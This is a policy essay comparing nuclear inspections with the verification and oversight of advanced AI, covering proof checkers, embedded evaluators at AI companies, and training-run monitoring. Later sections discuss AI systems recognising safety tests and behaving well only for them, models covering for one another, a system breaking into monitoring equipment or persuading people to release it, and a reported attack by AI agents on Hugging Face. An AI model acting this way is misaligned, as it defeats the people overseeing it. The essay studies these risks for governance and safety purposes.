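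1. Mathematicians write the statement to prove, using exact definitions.
2. The prover, which may be a person or an AI system, supplies every step.
3. The kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, from "A" and "if A, then B" it accepts "B".
4. If one step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. If all of them pass and the last one is the agreed statement, it accepts.

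A proof checker's kernel can check a step without any account of why the prover chose it or where the argument is going, so a more capable prover can't get an invalid step accepted by arguing for it more persuasively. The kernel also checks every step, whereas nuclear inspectors have to rely on samples.

People still have to trust a few things. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but it is only a few lines long, so experts can read it. The proof must not assume anything extra, and Lean can list the assumptions the proof uses. A very capable prover might also exploit a bug in the kernel, but independent checking programs make that much harder because the same exploit would have to work on all of them. Michael Rubinstein (2026), an outside mathematician, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own computer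 checks had confirmed the result, along with a 76,000-line version of the proof posted on November 25.

Few questions about AI safety can yet take this form. A proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has an exact definition of "this system will not deceive its users". Deception depends on what the user believes and what the system's words mean to that user, and no formal language describes these things well enough. Even an exact property is hard to prove about a large model, because training produces billions of numbers that are not arranged to help a checker. Researchers have proved narrow facts about small networks, for example that no tiny change to a picture will alter the label a network gives it.

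Ordinary software is more promising. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the core of an operating system does what its specification requires. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof needed about 200,000, which is too much work for most programs. AI that can write millions of lines of proof could change that. Developers might ask an AI system to prove that a program it has written never sends data to the internet, and a simple checker could confirm the proof even if the developers didn't trust the system. Proofs could also strengthen the software that confines an AI system, though they would still assume that the hardware works as described and that nobody with access can be persuaded to let the system out.

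### Evaluators inside the companies

Examiners depend on what developers let them see when a question cannot be stated as a theorem. Outside evaluators used to test mostly a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious damage while the company is using it internally, and because much of the risk depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which specialises in testing for deceptive behaviour, cites an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The attack arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outside evaluators usually tested.

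In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Sizov (2026), in *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access*, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station in large banks.

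In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are narrower. The table draws on the evaluators' announcements and on OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Company laptops, offices and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories; METR may say whether it thinks them justified |
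| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of models and records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may request other redactions |

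The fourth organisation at OpenAI, Goodfire, analyses what happens inside models during training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The nonprofit takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Readers will then know where the evaluators could not look, much as the IAEA reports which Iranian sites it can't visit.

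The evaluators' conversations with staff are also restricted. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

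Her criticism is serious, because an employee who must go through the company's front office is unlikely to report anything the company would rather hide. Defectors and talkative officials told the inspectors in Iraq a great deal that no instrument had shown them.

METR's work at Anthropic shows what inside access can achieve and how little of what is learned may reach the public. METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI use in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have worked this out from the released models alone.

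METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment, the company could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them rested on redacted evidence. Even after seeing the unredacted evidence, METR's researchers found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

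A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on December 4. White (2026) explains in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing details could help other developers move faster, and accepts that withholding them makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, answered the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason to withhold the details from the public but not from Parliament. In a letter of the same title, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

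## Whether the nuclear precedent carries over to a more capable adversary

The nuclear cases differ in what the inspectors lacked and in who made up for it.

| Case | Gaps | What inspectors measured or examined | Who supplied missing knowledge | Access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–94 | Build, knowledge | Age and isotopes of plutonium | Foreign laboratories, American satellites | Declared sites only | Inspectors exposed a false declaration but never learned how much plutonium was missing |
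| Iraq, to 1990 | Build, knowledge | Declared fuel | Nobody | Four places at Tuwaitha | Inspectors missed the programme |
| Iraq, 1991–98 | Build, knowledge | Buildings, documents, purchases, swipes | Foreign specialists and intelligence, a defector | Anywhere, after a lost war | Inspectors uncovered the programme |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Build, knowledge | Company files, aluminium tubes | Forensic specialists, the agency's own records | Wide | Inspectors rightly found no revived programme |
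| South Africa, 1993 | Build, knowledge | Uranium, production records, bomb parts | South Africa, a weapons engineer | Nearly everything they asked for | The state's account held together |
| Libya, 2003–04 | Build, knowledge | Bomb drawings, machine tools | Western intelligence, two weapons engineers | Guided visits | Inspectors judged Libya largely truthful |
| Iran, 2003 | Build (partly closed), knowledge | Uranium particles | An exile group, later Pakistan | Late, after Iran altered the workshop | Inspectors exposed secret centrifuge tests |
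| Iran, since June 2025 | Knowledge | Satellite images | Other governments | None at the bombed sites | Nobody outside can confirm where the enriched uranium is |
| Underground tests | Knowledge, and build for some countries | Seismic waves, xenon | American and Soviet test data | Not needed at a distance | The network detected all six North Korean tests; the 2020 event in China is unexplained |
| INF Treaty missiles | Knowledge | Size, weight, neutrons | The Soviet Union's own missiles | Factory gates and bases | Both sides destroyed their declared missiles |
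| Warhead trials | Knowledge, and build for Norway | Radiation behind a barrier | The host | A few rooms | No real inspection has used the devices |

In these cases, officials sometimes outwitted inspectors for a while, but no government was generally better at planning, inventing and deceiving than all the people the inspectors could call on.

The outcomes depended more on access and outside help than on the build gap. The IAEA missed Iraq's programme in 1990 and began to uncover it in 1991, although it had still never built an enrichment plant. Between those years it had gained both a right of entry and borrowed specialists, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The table is also biased towards success, because a programme that nobody ever found can't appear in it.

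### Why a weaker guard might still succeed

Physical limits apply to a cheat however intelligent it is. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so one that draws 10 megawatts has to release nearly 10 megawatts of heat from the building. A better planner can choose a better site or cover story but can't avoid releasing the heat.

Tracking chips and electricity helps inspectors less than it seems to, because a cleverer developer can find training methods that get more capability from the same amount of both.

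Hiding a large industrial effort is hard for anyone. As Daley points out, a big training run needs chips, power and coordination, and it can produce evidence before the model is finished. Suppose five independent checks each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret run, which gives them an 83 percent chance together. If a cleverer cheat cuts each chance to 10 percent, the combined chance is still 41 percent. But this assumes the checks fail independently, and an inventive cheat will look for one trick that defeats several. If a single cover story explained the chips, the electricity and the staff, the combined chance might fall to near 10 percent.

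The inspectors caught North Korea partly because it hadn't foreseen what they could measure. Against an adversary that plans better, a guard should rely mainly on checks that still work when the adversary fully understands them.

| Check | If the cheat understands it completely |
|---|---|
| Choosing cans, computing jobs or warheads at random | Still works if the cheat can't predict or rig the choice |
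| Recording seismic waves | Still works above a certain yield, because muffling has limits |
| Looking for a data centre's heat and power use | Still works for large sites, but the cheat can use many small ones |
| Dating separated plutonium | The cheat can declare the right dates and understate the amounts |
| Looking for a plant of a familiar type | The cheat can build a different type |
| Testing how an AI system behaves | Fails if the system recognises the test and behaves well for it |
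| Checking every step of a proof | Still works, but only for questions with an exact statement |

### What inspectors of AI would lack

Nuclear inspectors could draw on the knowledge of states that were far ahead of the ones they inspected. In AI, the inspected party may itself be among the most advanced. Participants at a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), stressed that private companies lead AI research, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons and kept control of them. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) adds that these companies can alter global security faster than states can design regulations.

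An AI inspectorate that needed someone like the Oak Ridge veteran would have to recruit from the company under inspection or from a competitor. A competitor a few months behind could probably explain much of what the inspectors found, but it would have a commercial reason to exaggerate the faults and copy the methods. If one developer pulled far ahead, its competitors might not understand its work either.

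AI capability also has no agreed unit that inspectors can count. In an essay for the same roundtable, Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, notes that nature was "somewhat kind" in making only two isotopes suitable for bombs. The IAEA could also use physics to work out a significant quantity of each largely in advance. Cochran thinks the agency's figure for plutonium is eight times too high, but he and the agency can both express the amount in kilograms. The danger of an AI system depends on its data, training methods and design as well as on compute.

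Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* similarly contrasts AI verification with inspections under the INF Treaty. Inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by physical measurement, but no such measurement confirms what an AI model will do.

Nuclear accounting also relies on theft reducing the stock, so that a thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. Copying an AI model leaves the original unchanged, so no material balance could reveal the theft. Training doesn't use up the chips either.

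Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that tests can show that an AI system has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. The IAEA can't strictly prove that a country has no secret plant either, but it can get closer to proof by tracking everything such a plant would need, as it did with centrifuge rotors in Iran. Nobody has a comparable list of what a dangerous AI capability needs.

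A new method might leave none of the traces inspectors expect, which was the fear behind the parity claim of 1946. Daley's current example is letting a trained model reason for longer, which an inspector watching only for training runs would miss.

People may doubt evidence even when it is the kind they expected to find. Panda recalls that American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, but analysts disagreed about whether the particles came from a bomb or from an accident or other release. President Truman seems to have remained doubtful well after that year. Recognising a breakthrough in AI from indirect evidence could be even harder.

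### Critics of the analogy

Scholars often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear field. Critics object to different parts of the comparison, and some of their objections matter more for inspection than others.

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, Panda and the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche argued that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful, improvable capability. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes the passage and explains that AI can cause harm later, when people misuse a released model on a large scale. A government that builds a bomb keeps it under guard, while a company may plan from the start to give millions of people access to its model. Inspectors would therefore need to finish before the release, and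 counting the developer's models afterwards would achieve little.

In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss the technology more than inspectors. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than creating international frameworks. A domestic focus would help inspection in one respect, because a government can order its own companies to admit inspectors, while the IAEA can't order a state to do so.

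Panda and McKeon defend a narrower use of the precedent. They consider the analogy troubled but think it gives useful guidance in some areas, including verification. Good verification, they say, helps governments avoid planning for the worst case. They also advise AI researchers to settle definitions early and prepare the technical work before politicians are ready for an agreement. The two essays are compatible, since people can learn from how governments negotiated inspections without thinking a model is like a bomb. But an inspector also needs to know how to detect deception by a better planner, which advice on negotiation doesn't cover.

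Others reject the approach more broadly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the analogy conceptually flawed because AI is a general-purpose technology. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) calls it a category error to apply arms control's method of counting and capping weapons to AI, where states compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories, talent and energy. That is a good objection to counting AI systems but a weaker one to counting chips, because chips are one of those inputs and inspectors can count them.

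### Daley's three warnings

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size and let monitors check it. Each side would get advance notice of the other's progress, but the agreement would not cap that progress. His three cautions are about what each side would have to reveal.

Checking compliance can expose secrets. Missile silos are easy to monitor because they are large, fixed and have few other uses. A fermenter is harder to monitor because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who examines it may learn a company's trade secrets. Data centres fall in between. They are big and visible, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. An inspector who checks how a country uses its chips may learn how fast it could mobilise them in a crisis.

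His second warning is that better monitoring can be better spying. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that a technology which improves monitoring doesn't always make arms control easier, because a rival can use the same information to gain a military advantage. AI makes this worse by extracting more from the same data. Even a year of daily "yes" or "no" answers on whether a data centre kept to its declaration, combined with power use, hiring and satellite images, might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. The host also has to consider what future AI might infer from records the monitor keeps today.

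Daley's third warning is that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. He draws this lesson from the dispute over three or seven inspections. Opponents of a test ban could assume the best possible conditions for muffling an explosion and call any remaining risk too high. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to do the same with compute thresholds.

He thinks these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Politicians in the rival country then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

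Making the guard as capable as its target would give the host more reason to keep the guard out, because a more capable inspector can infer more secrets from the same visit. Designers of warhead inspections instead proposed simple instruments, which a host can check more easily for leaks.

Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information and let the host check what it passes on. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. He also suggests joint tests of proposed methods before treaty positions become fixed. The seismologists who prepared the test ban's monitoring system spent two decades on such work, which would be too slow for AI.

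Past agreements show that states can sometimes overcome the fear of spying. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification, giving most weight to the number of checks and the depth of access. The American-Soviet START I treaty scored highest, at 58.7, and the INF Treaty scored 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8, despite the danger of biological weapons. The paper attributes the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that each superpower had the incentive and the ability to demand strict checks from the other.

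The 2015 agreement with Iran does not fit that explanation well. It scored 48.8 even though Iran was much weaker than the six powers it negotiated with, so relief from sanctions, rather than equality between the parties, may explain its score. The scores also measure the rules in each treaty rather than how much cheating inspectors caught.

### The argument that a guard must match its target

Rost, who runs an institute that studies the governance of superintelligent AI, makes a modern version of the parity claim. He accepts that an inspector can be less capable than the inspected party if the job is to measure physical things, but not if it is to judge capabilities.

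Rost starts from the idea that an overseer must be able to independently evaluate what it oversees. American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its owner keeps the method secret, but a statistician could assess it if a law forced the owner to disclose it. Disclosure is not enough when the system responds to being examined. Rost cites research in which AI models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy. An examiner who has every number inside such a model may still be unable to tell what it will do outside the test.

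People often rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. They check an expert's record and conflicts of interest, and whether rival experts agree. Rost argues that these checks fail for an AI system beyond human level. No independent experts at its level exist to contradict it, and its record comes largely from tests that it may have learned to game. A weaker guard therefore can't judge the system directly or rely on someone else who can.

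This last step makes the argument strong, because nuclear inspectors usually worked around their own limits by borrowing. Other AI systems might serve as the missing rivals, but if they were trained similarly, they might share the same faults or cover for one another.

The conclusion is still too broad, because a proof checker can check a proof from a far more capable AI system without any expert opinion. Rost also exempts the power to intervene from this conclusion. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works, just as the US Food and Drug Administration can recall a medical device.

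A guard with that power could forbid whatever it can't evaluate, much as the American advisers of 1946 wanted to forbid reactors outside international control. This would make the guard's job much easier, but it would block many harmless and useful systems, and some government would have to enforce the ban against companies with a lot to lose.

Rost's evidence for a general pattern is thin, as he admits. He rated six existing arrangements on six criteria by himself. One was the IAEA, which he included only as a model. He had ordered the other five by how far the AI surpasses its overseers. The arrangement for court sentencing tools was strained or failing on three criteria, the one for medical devices on one, the European Union's AI Act on three, Britain's AI Security Institute on four and AI companies' voluntary commitments on all six. But the voluntary commitments may score badly simply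 because they are voluntary, and without them the pattern is weak.

He also suspects that a system's ability to adapt to oversight matters more than its raw capability. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist could still be easy to govern because it doesn't react to being examined, while a much less capable system that does react could be harder to govern.

### A state or company hiding a training run

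This target is closest to the nuclear cases. Inspectors can track chips as they track uranium, demand entry to undeclared buildings, and use informants and foreign intelligence. Refusing to admit them is also a warning sign, though Iran's case shows that it can be ambiguous.

Daley distinguishes several ways to get around a compute threshold. The difficulty with a secret data centre, as with the plant at Natanz, is finding it. Splitting a training run among several companies or countries is much like taking 80 grams from each can of plutonium, because inspectors have to add up small amounts that look innocent on their own. A better training method lets a lawful run produce what the threshold was supposed to prevent, and the nuclear cases offer no lesson for that.

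Timing matters more for AI than in most nuclear cases. Daley points out that a regime that finds a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model can report it but can't warn of it in advance. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes about half an hour to copy over a connection of 1 gigabyte a second. Inspectors could take back 8 kg of stolen plutonium if they found it, but they could never be sure of having found every copy of a model. They would therefore need to check during the months of training.

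A state with a frontier model could also ask it to plan the concealment, which would introduce a reasoning gap between the state and its inspectors even though people were still in charge. The plan might avoid the mistakes that North Korea and Iran made. Any run would still need chips and electricity, so the precedent applies best to large runs and less well as smaller ones become sufficient.

Inspectors would also need states' consent. Panda recalls that states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. He thinks it will be very hard to find a similar bargain over AI that satisfies leading states, those close behind and those with little AI of their own.

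### A developer whose internal models surpass the examiner's

An examiner inside an AI company knows where the models are and who made them, so the nuclear lessons about access still apply. The examiner can follow a model from early training, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk watched the factory gate for years. Wan and colleagues think that such deep access will be much harder to obtain and justify for AI than reporting requirements, and that oversight of frontier models will probably stay selective.

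The supply of outside expertise does not carry over from nuclear inspection. South Africa and Libya had built or bought simple versions of a technology that the borrowed engineers knew well. If a company's internal model is the most capable in existence, no outsider has worked with anything like it, and even an honest company can't explain what it doesn't understand.

An examiner could borrow the company's models to help with the examination. The INF inspectors similarly used Soviet missiles as benchmarks, but they could check those benchmarks by having a canister opened. An examiner has no equally simple way to check whether a borrowed model is giving honest advice about related models.

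Another problem with voluntary commitments, according to Rost, is that the developer writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results. He suggests borrowing a rule from medical device regulation. The American regulator lets some manufacturers define in advance which changes they may make to an AI device, and any other change needs a new review. AI developers could likewise agree in advance on capability thresholds and test methods, which an outside regulator would enforce. This would stop a company from changing its own limits after a bad result. It would not help if the tests missed a capability, and Rost expects a system that games its evaluations to defeat such limits.

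### An AI system that plans its own concealment

With AI, the guard may own the building, the chips and the power supply. No IAEA inspector has had that much access to a state's programme. The closest nuclear equivalent was the 1946 proposal for an international authority that would own the dangerous plants.

The closest nuclear parallel in practice is Tarmiya, where inspectors had access but did not understand what they had seen until somebody who knew such plants looked at the photographs. An examiner with full access to an AI system may likewise fail to recognise a plan to deceive, and there is no veteran to consult, because nobody has built such a system by hand. The mostly low success rates of weaker guards in the oversight games suggest how much a gap in reasoning ability might hurt the guard.

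The IAEA's focus on material is the lesson that carries over best. A guard can similarly check whether an AI system uses unexplained compute, opens network connections or copies its own files. These checks don't require knowing the system's goals. However, they depend on the system being unable to break into the monitoring equipment or persuade somebody to help it, and a system that is better at planning would try both.

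A guard could also use an information barrier to protect the people outside an AI system, instead of a host's secrets, by limiting what the system can send out. A system limited to one yes or no a day would need a year to send 46 bytes, far too little for a copy of itself. But it could still give a wrong answer on a day when the answer mattered, and few people would pay to run an AI system that could say so little. Letting the system send more would make it more useful but would also give the guard more to check.
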